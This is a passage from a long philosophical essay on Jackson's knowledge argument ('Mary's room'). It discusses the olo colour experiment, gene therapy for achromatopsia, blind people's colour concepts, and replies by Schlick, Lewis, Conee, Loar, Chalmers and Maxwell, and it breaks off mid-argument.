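For the decisive matches the second square came from a laser whose wavelength they could adjust. A light of a single wavelength is the most saturated (the most vivid) that ordinary light of its hue can be. Every participant had to add white light to olo before it would match. If O is the cone signal of olo, w that of the added white and m that of the single-wavelength light, then

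O + w = m, so O = m − w

Since m is already on the edge of the range of colours ordinary light can produce, subtracting white from it gives a point outside that range. This conclusion does not require knowing anyone's exact cone sensitivities, because participants compared the two lights directly.

The matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres, which look teal. On a saturation scale from 1 to 4, participants always gave olo a 4 and gave the single-wavelength lights of matching hue an average of 2.9. They described olo's hue with words such as "teal" and "green, a little blue".

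As a control, the researchers included trials in which each pulse landed two cones away from its target. The light was the same, but the colour participants saw shifted back towards the laser's natural colour. In another test, participants had to say which way a red line was tilted or a red dot was turning on an olo background. They did this reliably when the pulses were aimed accurately, but could only guess when they were not.

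The device did not produce pure olo. The researchers estimate that the targeted cones captured only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and that neighbouring cones captured the rest. A rough calculation with their model shows the effect on 100 cones in the proportions found in two participants (62 L, 30 M and 8 S) when one unit of light is aimed at each M cone. Of the 30 units, 10 stay in the targeted cones, or a third of a unit each. The other 20 spread over all 100 cones, adding 0.2 to each. Each M cone therefore receives about 0.53 units and each L cone 0.2.

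At 543 nanometres, one of the two wavelengths used, L and M cones are about equally sensitive, so the M response is about 2.7 times the L response. For an ordinary pure green light of 520 nanometres, the ratio is only about 1.3, so the colour was still well outside the normal range. But the researchers had not predicted how far it would fall short of pure olo, because they got the figure of one third by fitting their model to the finished matches.

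The experiment calls for some caution because three of the five participants were coauthors who knew its purpose, although they did not know which trials were controls. The square also did not look uniform, and the researchers told participants to match whichever part looked least like the laser's natural colour, which favoured the strongest version of olo that each person saw. But that instruction does not explain why olo disappeared in the control trials, where participants had the same instruction.

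Vision scientists outside the team mostly praised the technique and argued about the word "new". John Barbur, of City St George's, University of London, said it was a more saturated green, not a new colour, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon says that olo is not a new hue and that other people have probably seen it before. He suggests that someone who adapts to the complementary colour and then looks at a blue-green light might see the same colour, and that an experiment could settle this. Fong and colleagues cite one such method, Churchland's, but point out that after-images are too brief to measure precisely.

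In *Scientists claim to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before*, Khalil quotes Ren Ng, a coauthor and participant, who defended the word "new" by saying that someone who has only ever seen pastel pinks would think of a vivid red shirt as a new colour. Most of this disagreement is about how to count colours. If a colour is a combination of hue, saturation and brightness, olo is new to anyone who has never seen teal that vivid, but it isn't new if only a new hue counts.

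Jackson's Fred sees an additional hue, which would be a much larger novelty than olo. The philosopher Evan Thompson noted in *Novel colours* that philosophers had discussed Mary at length but, as far as he knew, had not discussed Fred at all. Olo doesn't help us understand Fred's experience, because it extends a familiar series of colours and doesn't add a new one.

For that reason, people can partly imagine it. Scientific American's *This Impossible New Color Is So Rare* suggests picturing the most vivid teal on a computer screen, then increasing its saturation to that of a teal laser pointer and beyond. In the simple three-number model used for the missing shade of blue, this means extending the line from grey through teal. If middle grey is (0, 0, 5) and vivid teal is (−6, −2, 5), going half as far again gives (−9, −3, 5).

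Adding white to a light can change its hue as well as its saturation, which vision scientists call the Abney effect. Fong and colleagues therefore warn that undiluted olo may not have exactly the same hue as the light that matched olo mixed with white. So far, the only evidence about its undiluted hue is how five people described it.

The theory predicted in advance that pure M signals would lie outside the normal range, and so that a match would need added white, but it did not predict what the colour would look like. The NZ Herald quoted Ng as saying that the team expected an unprecedented signal but "didn't know what the brain would do with it". His surprise is weak evidence about Mary, because his theory of how the brain turns cone signals into colour names was incomplete, and a better one might have predicted every word the participants used.

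### Seeing with cones for the first time

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, came closer than almost anyone to Mary's situation. He had complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which the cones do not work, so he saw only with his rods, the cells that other people use in dim light. Because there is only one type of rod, his eyes recorded one value for each point in view instead of the three that cones normally provide. He compared his vision to an old type of black-and-white film on which reds come out very dark. In a personal account published in 1990, Nordby wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and of how colour receptors work did not help him understand what colours are really like.

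Nordby's testimony supports the usual judgement about Mary, since he knew from his own case what it was like to have the theory without the experience. But he had only the colour science of the 1980s, which was incomplete, so Dennett could reply that he didn't know enough. He also never gained cone vision, so he could not compare seeing red with what he had expected.

Gene therapy has since given a few people with the condition some cone function. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied four patients whose cones did not work because of a faulty CNGA3 gene. Doctors had put working copies of the gene into the retina of one eye, so each patient could compare the treated eye with the untreated one.

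Rods and cones differ most in sensitivity at long wavelengths, so the researchers expected a treated eye to gain most from red light. The patients did not report a dramatic change in their vision, and standard clinical tests found no colour vision. But the patients consistently said that red objects on a dark background looked different from before. In tests designed for them, they could detect a coloured patch only with the treated eye. How light different colours looked to them still fitted a model based on rods. They were also slow to find a coloured target among others, so the colour did not stand out to them as it would to most people.

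The theory predicted little about what the new sensation would be like, and the patients' descriptions don't settle it. According to Drug Discovery News' *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, one patient said that red looked as if it were "on a different level from the screen", like another dimension. The patient might have been experiencing red faintly, without the colour words to describe it, or might equally have been experiencing some other visual effect, such as an apparent difference in depth. A scientist could not tell which just from knowing every cone signal in the treated eye.

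Another difficulty is that the patients' visual cortex had developed without cone signals. Tests between one and three years after treatment found little sign that it had adapted to them, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Mary, by contrast, has working cones and a working cortex, and has lacked only the right stimulus. If someone's brain cannot fully use a new signal, their failure to see red is evidence about development, not about what a complete theory leaves out.

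Gene therapy may work better in younger brains. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2022) studied four children aged 10 to 15 before and after gene therapy for achromatopsia, using patterns that only cones could detect. In two of the children, brain scans showed new responses to these patterns in the visual cortex, arranged as a map of the visual field, and these two children became better at detecting them. These results are good evidence that cone signals reached the cortex and that the children could use them, but they do not show whether anything looked coloured.

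Researchers used gene therapy to give adult squirrel monkeys a third type of cone, and the animals began to behave as if they had ordinary three-cone colour vision. The monkeys may have succeeded where the patients struggled because they already had two working types of cone and a brain accustomed to comparing them. The study showed what the monkeys could tell apart, which is all that any physical theory would have predicted, but Fong and colleagues point out that it could not show what the new colours were like for them.

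### What people blind from birth know about colour

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Philosophers have often taken such stories to show that people who have never seen can learn facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow, without really understanding it.

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations. They made the same kind of inference about invented objects.

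*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people can also say that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that people arrange the colours in a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people share the widespread impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Some of this association must therefore arise without sight, probably through language, and the rest may come from seeing.

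Blind people's knowledge of colour has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but a few did not, and none relied on colour when sorting them. Blind and sighted people also seem to use different parts of the brain for the same task. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports a study in which people judged how similar colour words were while their brains were scanned. The pattern of similarity appeared in a colour-processing region of the visual cortex in sighted people and in regions involved in language in blind people.

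These findings support Dennett's view in one respect. Ordinary conversation conveys far more about colour than Locke's story suggests, and a treatise of ten billion words would presumably convey even more. But as far as anyone has tested, conversation has conveyed only which things share colours, why they do, and which colours are alike. Maxwell would count this as knowledge of red as sorted. The brain scans add little, because two people can store the same information in different places.

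These experiments could not show whether the participants knew what red looks like, because anyone who knew how other people use colour words, including Feigl's Martian, could have answered the questions. Unlike Mary, who eventually sees a tomato, people blind from birth never get to find out whether their expectations were right.

### Could an experiment come closer to Mary?

Jackson's story requires a person who has complete physical knowledge and has never experienced colour, but whose brain could do so immediately. Apart from the complete knowledge, the hardest thing to arrange is a brain like that. People who have seen colours all their lives have suitable brains, but they can use the colours they know to imagine a new one. People who grew up without cone signals have no familiar colours to draw on, but their brains may be unable to use the signals when they arrive.

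A colour-blind vision scientist might be the best compromise. The visual system of someone with two working types of cone has compared cone signals since infancy, but that person may never have seen anything as red or green. Fong and colleagues suggest using their device to give colour-blind people the signals of a third cone type, and Ng told Scientific American that such an experience would last only as long as the stimulation. The scientist could write down beforehand what she expected to see and say, and which colours she expected to match.

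Even perfect predictions would leave the main question open. If she recognised red at once, she might have inferred its name from her own reactions, as Dennett's Mary could have done with the blue banana. If she was surprised, Dennett could say that she had not studied enough. Testing her beforehand would not help either, because she could answer verbal questions from predictive knowledge alone, and questions that required her to look at red would give her the experience she was supposed to lack. The most useful evidence would be her own judgement, when she first saw red, of whether it looked the way she had expected.

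## What a person gains on first seeing red

If the colour-blind scientist found that red did not look the way she had expected, she would have gained something by looking. Most philosophers think Mary would also gain something, but they disagree about whether it is a fact, a skill, a concept or an acquaintance that may not be knowledge at all. Jackson's story makes this harder to settle because Mary sees a colour that is new to her and, since she knows she is looking at a ripe tomato, learns at the same time how tomatoes look to other people.

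### Marianna and the four slides

Martine Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995) separates seeing colours for the first time from learning which of them other people see in a clear sky. Marianna, like Mary, grows up in black-and-white surroundings. Before she goes outside, she sees objects that could be any colour, such as abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but no yellow bananas or pictures of landscapes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she then looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and wonders which of them looks to her the way a clear sky looks to other people. She may wrongly conclude that it is the red one. She finds out only when she goes outside and sees the sky.

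Marianna may also have believed all this time that the sky looks blue to people with ordinary eyesight, because her friends told her so. Nida-Rümelin calls this a nonphenomenal belief, and a person can hold it with no idea of how blue looks. A phenomenal belief uses the concept that a person forms by seeing the colour. Marianna can therefore hold the correct nonphenomenal belief that the sky looks blue to other people and the wrong phenomenal belief that it looks to them the way the red slide looks to her. Nida-Rümelin (1998), in *On Belief About Experiences*, recommends stating the knowledge argument in terms of phenomenal belief and dropping the phrase "knowing what it's like". When Marianna looks at the slides, she knows in a sense what seeing blue is like, but she doesn't know that the sky gives other people that experience.

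Suppose Marianna assumes the four slides are red, blue, green and yellow in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of pairing the four names with the four looks. Seeing the sky settles one pair and leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, a ripe banana leaves 2, and a tomato leaves 1. Before she saw the slides, she could not have been undecided among the 24, because she had no looks to pair with the names. Seeing the slides let her ask which look went with which name, and she found out by matching the looks with things outside.

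Nida-Rümelin thinks the knowledge argument is about matching the looks to the colours, which fits Jackson's insistence that Mary was missing something about other people. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks the puzzling part is encountering the looks in the first place. He seems to be right, because Marianna could use her science to do the matching. She could measure the light from each slide with a spectrometer, work out the cone signals and label all four slides without leaving the building, but no instrument would have shown her how the colours look before she saw them.

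### Is meeting a colour a kind of knowledge?

Moritz Schlick, a philosopher who trained as a physicist and led the Vienna Circle between the wars, thought that just seeing a colour was not knowledge. German has one verb, *kennen*, for being acquainted with something and another, *erkennen*, for coming to know what it is, and Schlick thought philosophers had long confused the two.

For Schlick, to know something is always to know it *as* something. In an example of his, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, a man sees something approaching from far off and recognises it as an animal, then as a dog, and finally as his own dog, Fritz. Someone who loses herself in a blue sky only experiences the blue. In *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936*, a collection of his writings that includes the lectures *Form and Content*, Schlick calls this enjoyment. To know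 that the sky is blue, she has to compare the colour with others and recognise it as the one she learned to call "blue". A physicist goes further and replaces "blue" with a description of the light.

Schlick had several reasons for refusing to call the enjoyment knowledge. He argued that people want knowledge so that they can find their way among things and predict how those things will behave, and that becoming one with an object does not help with that. "Does gold know the nature of gold?" he asked. If acquaintance were the most perfect knowledge, people would already know everything about their own minds and psychologists would have nothing to find out. He also considered the traveller who sees the Egyptian pyramids and says that now at last he knows them. Schlick thought that the traveller had wanted a thrill, and could have gained knowledge of the pyramids by reading a book or sending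 someone else to observe them. In *Schlick on the Source of the 'Great Errors in Philosophy'*, Textor (2018) interprets Schlick as holding that acquaintance is an evaluative attitude.

On this account, Marianna gains only an experience when she first sees the colours, and gains knowledge later, when she recognises the colour of the sky as the colour of a certain slide. But she is unlikely to have the experience without knowledge for long. As soon as she looks from a blue table to a blue patch in a painting and recognises the patch as the same colour, she has the two terms that Schlick requires for knowledge.

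Schlick's argument from prediction also depends a good deal on how he defines "knowledge". If only what helps with prediction counts as knowledge, then nothing Mary gains on seeing red can count, since her predictions about colour vision were already perfect. Schlick said openly that people should choose definitions on practical grounds, and he would not have contradicted someone who thought acquaintance far more important than knowledge. A reader can accept his definition and still hold that Mary gains something that predictive knowledge does not contain, as long as they call it something else.

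Crane objects that Mary learns something she can put into a sentence. On seeing the tomato she can say, "Red looks like this!" The sentence is true, but if someone had painted the tomato blue, she would have said the same words and been wrong. She can also put the sentence after "if" and reason from it, which she could not do with a mere thrill. In an example Crane takes from the philosopher Brian Loar, she may think that if red looks like this, then dogs either see it that way too or they don't.

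Schlick's answer was that sentences convey only structure, the order in which the elements of experience stand, and that no one ever communicates the greenness of green. Mary's sentence would then tell her listeners where red stands among the colours, which she already knew. It is hard to believe that the sentence means no more than that to her. Joia Lewis, in *Schlick's Critique of Positivism*, describes how in the 1930s Schlick tried to base scientific knowledge on the fleeting moments of experience that he had once excluded from it. He called them "the unshakeable points of contact between knowledge and reality".

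### New abilities

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed with Jackson that Mary learns something, but denied that she learns a fact. On their view, she gains an ability. Most people similarly cannot learn to ride a bicycle from a book, however much information it contains. Nemirow held that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis included more abilities. In a passage that Markunas quotes in *Knowledge By Acquaintance*, he uses the example of Vegemite, the salty yeast spread. Someone who tastes it for the first time can afterwards remember and imagine the taste, and Lewis added that she can recognise it when she tastes it again. On his view, knowing what Vegemite is like consists only of having these abilities.

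Lewis argued partly by elimination that a person who first sees red gains abilities. He saw only one alternative, that experience supplies a special sort of information, which rules out possibilities that all the physical information leaves open. He thought such information would contradict physicalism. Since the abilities explain whatever the special information would explain, and contradict nothing, he preferred the abilities. The argument will persuade physicalists more than anyone else, because someone with no commitment to physicalism has no reason to reject special information for contradicting it.

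Earl Conee argues against Nemirow with the example of Martha, who is extremely good at visualising a shade that lies between two she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red but never cherry red, and someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee thinks that until she does, she doesn't know what seeing it is like. Similarly, many people can multiply 17 by 24 but don't know that the answer is 408 until they do the sum.

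The example is a weaker objection to Lewis, because his list of abilities includes remembering, and Martha has no experience of cherry red to remember. Once she has pictured the shade, she can recall it without constructing it from neighbouring shades. A defender of Lewis can say that this ability to recall the shade is the one that matters.

But other cases are hard to explain if knowing what a colour is like requires being able to remember it. Someone seeing green for the first time surely knows what it is like while she is looking, before she has anything to remember. Conee and Alter describe a person who cannot visualise colours at all, but seems to know what seeing green is like while she stares at something green. Markunas imagines a patient whose Alzheimer's disease makes him forget the colour red every night. Each morning he sees his red coffee mug and marvels at a colour that seems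 new to him. He cannot remember, recognise or imagine red, yet it seems wrong to say that he doesn't know what it looks like while he is looking at it.

In 2000 the philosopher Michael Tye proposed that someone knows what an experience is like if she has the abilities Lewis described, or if she is having the experience, attends to it and thinks of it as *this*. The second condition is meant to cover people who lack those abilities. The thought that the experience of red is *this* can be true or false, so Tye had to give up the claim that Mary learns no facts. He said that the fact she learns is physical.

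The ability view assumes that knowing how to do something is different from knowing a fact. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against this in 2001. On their account, a person who knows how to do something knows, of some way w, that w is a way for her to do it, and she thinks of w in a practical manner. Yuri Cath replies on Lewis's behalf that Mary could have known in her room, in theoretical terms, that w is a way to imagine red, and that on seeing red she comes to know the same fact in the practical manner. This preserves Lewis's claim that she learns no new fact, but it comes close to saying that she knows an old fact in a new way, which is a rival to his view.

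Marianna's case also shows how much the abilities leave unexplained. After a few days among the chairs and tables, she can remember, imagine and recognise all the colours on the slides, but she still doesn't know which of them the sky has. Lewis could answer that she lacks only some ordinary information about four slides that nobody has let her measure. That answer seems right, but he still has to account for her first meeting with the colours. The abilities look more like results of what she gains in that meeting than like the gain itself. Brie Gertler similarly argues that a person can recognise an experience of red because she knows what it is like, not the other way round.

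### Knowing a colour as one knows a city

Conee thought that there is a third kind of knowledge besides knowing facts and knowing how. Someone can know many facts about a city, and even know from maps how to find her way around it, without knowing the city. Knowing a thing in this sense requires the most direct familiarity possible with it. For a quality, Conee thought, this means experiencing it and noticing it at the time, because someone who sees a colour without noticing it doesn't learn what it is like. On this view, Mary already knew every fact about the quality that experiences of red have, including who has such experiences and when, but she gains knowledge of the quality itself when she first sees red. Schlick could have accepted most of this while denying that such familiarity is knowledge.

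Conee described the state as "neither ineffable nor unmistakable". The account handles Martha's case easily, since she has never experienced or pictured cherry red. Alter objects, much as Crane does, that acquaintance with the quality allows Mary to learn the fact that an experience has *this* quality. Conee can reply that she already knew this fact under the scientific name for the quality.

Several philosophers accept that reply but still argue that her knowledge is new. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, and more recently Alex Grzankowski and Tye, hold that what someone believes depends partly on how she is acquainted with the things her belief is about. If so, a new acquaintance with those things also gives her new factual knowledge.

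Gertler also asks why having an experience should be the most direct way to know its quality, when nobody comes to know the property of weighing a ton by weighing a ton. She argues that a dualist can explain why experiences are special in this way and a physicalist cannot.

Churchland sketched a physicalist explanation in 1985. He argued that the brain stores sentences in one format and represents colours in another, non-linguistic one, and that it may use hundreds of formats. On this account, Mary has filled the sentence store but left the colour store empty, which would also explain why she can't put what she gains into words. The account explains very well why reading does not fill the colour store, but does much less to explain why having a full one should feel like anything.

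Markunas complains that Conee never explains what direct awareness is, and so gives only the outline of an answer. He proposes that being acquainted with something is exercising a capacity to single it out from other things of its kind, and he applies this even to numbers, which nobody can see. The blind engineer's sorting apparatus is a problem for this proposal when it is applied to colours, because the apparatus singles out red very reliably. To distinguish Mary from the apparatus, one has to add that she singles out red *consciously*, and then it is hard to see how much the singling out contributes to the explanation.

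### A known fact under a new concept

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalists say that when Mary first sees red, she comes to know a fact she already knew, but under a phenomenal concept she did not have before. Similarly, someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both names refer to Venus. Mary already knew that people who look at tomatoes undergo a certain brain process, and she now knows this through a concept she could acquire only by undergoing the process herself.

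Physicalists who say that Mary gains a new phenomenal concept when she first sees red have to explain how that concept comes to be about a brain process. On Loar's influential account, published in 1990 and revised in 1997, having the concept means being able to recognise a type of experience while having it. When Mary thinks "that sort of experience again", her thought is about whatever property triggers the recognition. Loar held that this property is physical, although nobody could tell that just from having the concept. He thought Jackson had mistaken a difference between two concepts for a difference between two properties.

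David Papineau proposed in 1996 that people think about their experiences by reproducing them in imagination, which Mary could not do with red before she had seen it. In 2002 he proposed that an experience works in a thought about it like a word in quotation marks. In the sentence "'Red' has three letters", the word between the marks stands for itself. Likewise, a thought about seeing red would contain an example of the experience and use it to refer to experiences of that kind. Papineau had given up this theory by 2007, but Katalin Balog has developed a more elaborate version of it.

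The comparison with Venus raises a problem for all these accounts. A person can fail to realise that the morning star is the evening star because each name picks out the planet by a different property, its visibility in the morning or in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work like that, her new concept also picks out the brain process by some property, and the obvious candidate is how it feels to undergo it. The physicalist, having identified the look of red with a brain process, would then need a second look, belonging to the process, to explain how Mary thinks about it. Stephen White and David Chalmers have both developed this objection.

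Loar replied that a phenomenal concept refers to a property directly, without using a second property to pick it out. His critics think this makes the concept too thin. A smoke alarm also responds directly to smoke, but smoke is not present to the alarm in the way red is present to someone looking at a tomato. Joseph Levine doubts that Loar's account captures this intimacy, and thinks the quotation theories fail to capture it too.

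Markunas raises an objection from David Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. A reader of comics can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent does, but only because she doesn't know everything about Superman. Anyone who did would know that he is Clark Kent. Mary knows everything physical about red, so if she is ignorant in the same way as the reader, she is missing something non-physical. Loar's defenders can answer that the cases differ, because the reader could have found the sentence "Superman is Clark Kent" in a book and understood it, while no sentence in Mary's library expresses her new concept. That answer is consistent, but it means that the Superman example, which many people use to explain the view, illustrates only part of it.

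Derek Ball denies that there are phenomenal concepts in the sense the argument requires, and Tye, who once accepted them, came to agree. People often have a concept they barely understand because they rely on others who understand it better. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether there are elms in the park. Mary talks and writes to people who have seen red, so she already has their concept of it. Alter replies that she gains mastery of the concept, which she could not borrow from anyone. Marianna's case supports him. Relying on her friends, she correctly believed that the sky looks blue to people, but she still could not have pointed to the right slide.

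### Would physics predict that Mary learns something?

The phenomenal-concept strategy has an advantage over the other answers. If it works, the complete physical theory predicts Mary's ignorance rather than merely allowing for it. Suppose Mary applies Maxwell's rule U, which turns the state of an isolated system at one time into its state at another, to a system made up of herself, her room and a tomato outside the door. Let N be the brain process that goes with seeing red. Reading a complete description of N puts Mary's brain into various states, but N is not one of them. If she calculates what happens at every moment before the door opens, she will never find N in her own brain. She will find it just after she sees the tomato, and later she will find the lasting changes that allow her brain to run something like N again when she imagines red. The calculation will probably also show her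 saying "so that's what it's like!"

The theory implies that a creature with a brain like Mary's would form new thoughts on seeing red that it could not have formed by studying, and would be inclined to say that it had discovered something the books left out. Physicalists can therefore explain why Jackson's argument seems convincing even though they think it fails. In their view, the limits of studying do not show that seeing red is not physical, just as food is physical even though reading a cookery book feeds nobody.

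Reading about a state does not put the reader in it, but this point alone is not enough to defend physicalism. A doctor can read about diabetes without getting it, and can know everything about the disease except what it is like to have it. The physicalist has to explain this exception, and does so by adding that some concepts of a state are available only to people who have been in it, and that physics can explain how people come to have these concepts.

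Chalmers has tried to show that no account of phenomenal concepts can do both things the physicalist needs. His argument, set out in papers of 2004 and 2007, is a dilemma. Let P be the complete physical description of the world. Let C be whatever feature of human minds, such as having Loar's recognitional concepts, the physicalist uses to explain why someone could know P without knowing what red is like. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a world in which P is true and C is absent.

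- If we can, then P does not explain C, since there is as much of a gap between the two as between P and the look of red. The physicalist has explained one puzzle by introducing another.
- If we cannot, then anything physically identical to a human being has C, and that includes a zombie, which has no experiences. A zombie Mary would walk out of her room, undergo N and say "so that's what it's like!" But on Chalmers's view she would not learn what Mary learns, because for a zombie there is nothing that seeing red is like. Both of them have C and only one of them gains the knowledge, so C does not explain the knowledge.

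Some physicalists reply to the second half of Chalmers's argument that zombie Mary's situation, described without assuming anything about experience, is just like Mary's. Both enter a new state, acquire a new and direct way of thinking about it, and could not have derived those thoughts from their books. Chalmers will say that this leaves out the one thing that matters, but physicalists think zombies are impossible, so they will not accept that a physical duplicate of Mary could lack it.

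A physicalist can also accept the first half. If C refers to how experiences feel, phenomenal concepts already explain why C seems separable from physics. The explanation then applies to itself, which Chalmers's supporters regard as circular. Balog, who defended the strategy in 2012, is among those who think it survives Chalmers's argument.

Physicalists and dualists can both accept the calculation with U, because a zombie's vocal cords would move in exactly the same way. The calculation explains why Mary would say that she had learned something, but the two sides disagree about whether it also explains her learning it. Physicalists can fairly claim to have shown that Mary's surprise is no evidence against their view, but it is no evidence for it either, because both sides would expect the same words from the same physics.

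### What the world would have to be like

Some of these answers support physicalism less than their defenders would like. Lewis offered the ability view as a defence of physicalism, but a dualist can agree that Mary acquires the abilities and add that she also learns a fact. Conee said explicitly that his account neither implies physicalism nor excludes it. On his account, attentively experiencing red might be a complicated brain state or a simple relation between a soul and a non-physical quality. The phenomenal-concept view is less neutral, since Loar and Papineau say that the fact Mary knows in a new way is physical. However, they have only described how that could be true.

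If Mary does learn a new fact, then Jackson's strong version seems to succeed. Some physicalists have tried to accept the new fact and keep physicalism. Moran (2023) distinguished narrowly physical facts, which fundamental physics reveals, from broadly physical facts, which depend wholly on the narrowly physical ones. What red looks like is then a broadly physical fact that Mary cannot learn in her room. Robert Howell similarly holds that the argument refutes only objectivism, the view that an objective description of the world could be complete. Crane's appeal to subjective facts is similar. It is difficult to say why such facts should count as physical when no physical description states them. Broad, who was an emergentist and not a physicalist, could also say that the smell of ammonia depends entirely on molecules and nerves.

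Dualists accept that a person learns a new fact on first seeing red, and say that this fact involves a non-physical property. Most dualists today are property dualists, who think that people have no soul separate from the brain but that some properties of brain processes are not physical.

For what Mary learns to count against physicalism, seeing red has to tell her something about the nature of the experience. People saw and drank water for thousands of years without finding out that it was H₂O, because water has a nature that its appearance does not reveal. Nida-Rümelin and other dualists argue that the look of red has no such hidden nature, and that someone with a phenomenal concept of it understands what having that look consists in. Philip Goff argues that if physicalism were true, Mary would have known the complete nature of red experiences from her books, and seeing red could not reveal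 anything more about it.

A physicalist will deny that looking at a tomato reveals the whole nature of anything. Mary finds out that the experience is like *this*, but it is harder to see how she could find out that there is nothing more to the experience than what it is like. The dualist needs this further claim, and most people would probably not be sure of it just from seeing red.

A well-known problem for dualism is that if physical causes are enough to produce everything people do, the non-physical property seems to have nothing left to cause. This problem eventually led Jackson to abandon his own argument. In 2016, Saad used the Mary story against dualists who think that the physical facts and the facts about qualities, such as colours, together determine everything else. He argued that even if Mary knew all of those facts, she could not work out the facts about people's *awareness*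 of the qualities.

Maxwell's position falls between physicalism and property dualism. He held that a single brain process, N, has both physical and experiential aspects. The complete physical theory T covers only the physical aspects, and people normally learn the experiential ones by having N occur in their own brains. So Mary knew N very well in her room, but only under its physical aspects, and when she sees the tomato she learns more about the same process.

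Loar could accept nearly all of this, since he too thought the sensation is the brain process. They disagree about why one process seems to have two sides. Loar holds that Mary has two concepts of a single physical property, while Maxwell holds that the process has features that no physical description includes, and that it would have them even if nobody had a concept of them.

That makes Maxwell hard to distinguish from a property dualist, except mainly in what he takes physics to be. A property dualist tends to treat the look of red as an addition to a physical world that could have existed without it. Maxwell thinks it was there all along, and that physicists left it out because they did not need it for prediction. This is a natural explanation of why T would omit the look of red, but it does not explain why N has that look rather than the look of green. His speculation about a single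 mapping between sensations and brain processes was an attempt to begin explaining this.

Russellian monists agree with Maxwell that physics leaves something out. Physicists can say how strongly two electrons repel each other at any distance, but according to the monists this describes only a structure, and something must have that structure. They hold that this something is conscious experience, or whatever makes it up. Mary knew the structure of N in complete detail, and on this view she becomes acquainted with part of what has that structure when she sees red.

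On this view, T can make all its predictions without a term for the look of red because it already refers to the ingredients of that look by describing what they do. The look of red would also have effects, since it would belong to the things whose effects physicists describe. This is the main reason the view appeals to people who find the arguments against physicalism convincing but dislike the thought that experiences cause nothing.

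Monism faces a difficulty too, because the electrons in N are just like those in a kidney or a saucepan, and physicists recognise only a few kinds of basic particle. The monist has to explain how so few inner natures could combine to produce the look of red in one place, the smell of ammonia in another, and apparently no experience at all in the saucepan. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and no solution is generally accepted. Nobody has an independent way of finding out what the inner nature of an electron is, so it is hard to know even what a solution would look like.

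Schlick attacked relatives of this view twice. In *Form and Content* he wrote that metaphysicians who search for the inner nature of things find it only in their own perceptions and feelings, which they call mental, and then claim that the inner nature of everything is mental. He thought this claim meant nothing, because "mental" was just another word for whatever they were acquainted with. A present-day Russellian monist can avoid part of this criticism by saying that the inner natures of particles need not be mental, as long as they make up something mental when they combine in a brain, though she then says rather little about what they are.

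In *On the Relation Between Psychological and Physical Concepts* (1935), Schlick responded to the complaint that physicists provide only an "empty space-time hull" that psychologists have to fill. He argued that, as far as experience shows, whenever something in the world changes or stays the same, something physicists can measure does so too. Light of one exact shade of red, for example, always gives the same frequency reading. The converse holds only if the physical description includes the viewer's state, because a tired eye or the drug santonin can change the colour a person sees without any change in the light. Schlick concluded that physical language can describe every event. He stressed that people learned this from experience, just as they learned that England is an island, and that the world might have been different.

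A description can be complete in this sense and still leave something out. A library can give every book its own number, and a person who has memorised the catalogue may not have read any of the books. Maxwell, the property dualist, the Russellian monist and the physicalist can all accept that every difference in how things look goes with some physical difference. The physicalist adds that, unlike a book and its number, the two are the same thing.

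## Can people know their own experiences if physics does not need them?

Maxwell, most dualists and most physicalists agree that physicists can predict every instrument reading without a term for how red looks. A critic can use this agreement to argue against the two-domain distinction. If no reading depends on how red looks, it is hard to see how anyone could find out how it looks, and experience seems unknowable in principle.

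"Unknowable in principle" can mean at least three things:

- Nobody could derive what red looks like from a physical theory, however complete.
- Nobody could know what red looks like without having had the experience of red.
- Nobody could know what red looks like at all, not even while looking at a tomato.

The two-domain distinction is only the claim that nobody could derive the look of red from physics. It leaves open whether a person must have seen red to know what it looks like. The case of Swamp Mary, in which lightning rearranges Mary's brain, suggests that she need not have. Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia*, also came to think that a false "memory" trace in the brain would be enough. The claim that nobody knows what red looks like contradicts the distinction, which compares two kinds of knowledge that people have. The critic therefore has to show that anyone who accepts the distinction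 is unintentionally committed to that claim. The strongest attempt concerns a person's knowledge of her own experience, where one would expect the least difficulty.

### From an unneeded look to an unknown one

The argument runs as follows:

1. A complete physical theory predicts every physical event from earlier physical states, and it has no term for the look of red.
2. Physical causes are therefore enough to produce every physical event, and the look of red causes none of them.
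3. When Mary sees the tomato and says "So that is red!", her vocal cords and the air move. The look of red does not cause these movements.
4. Her belief that red looks like *this* arises from processes in her brain, so the look of red does not cause the belief either.
5. A person knows about something only if it helps to cause her belief about it.
6. Mary therefore does not know what red looks like, and nor does anyone else.

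Maxwell's rule U, which takes a system from one physical state s to a later one, makes the problem easy to see. Let E(t) stand for the experiences in the system at time t, and let f be the rule that says which experiences go with which physical state:

E(t) = f(s(t))

s(t′) = U(s(t), t′ − t)

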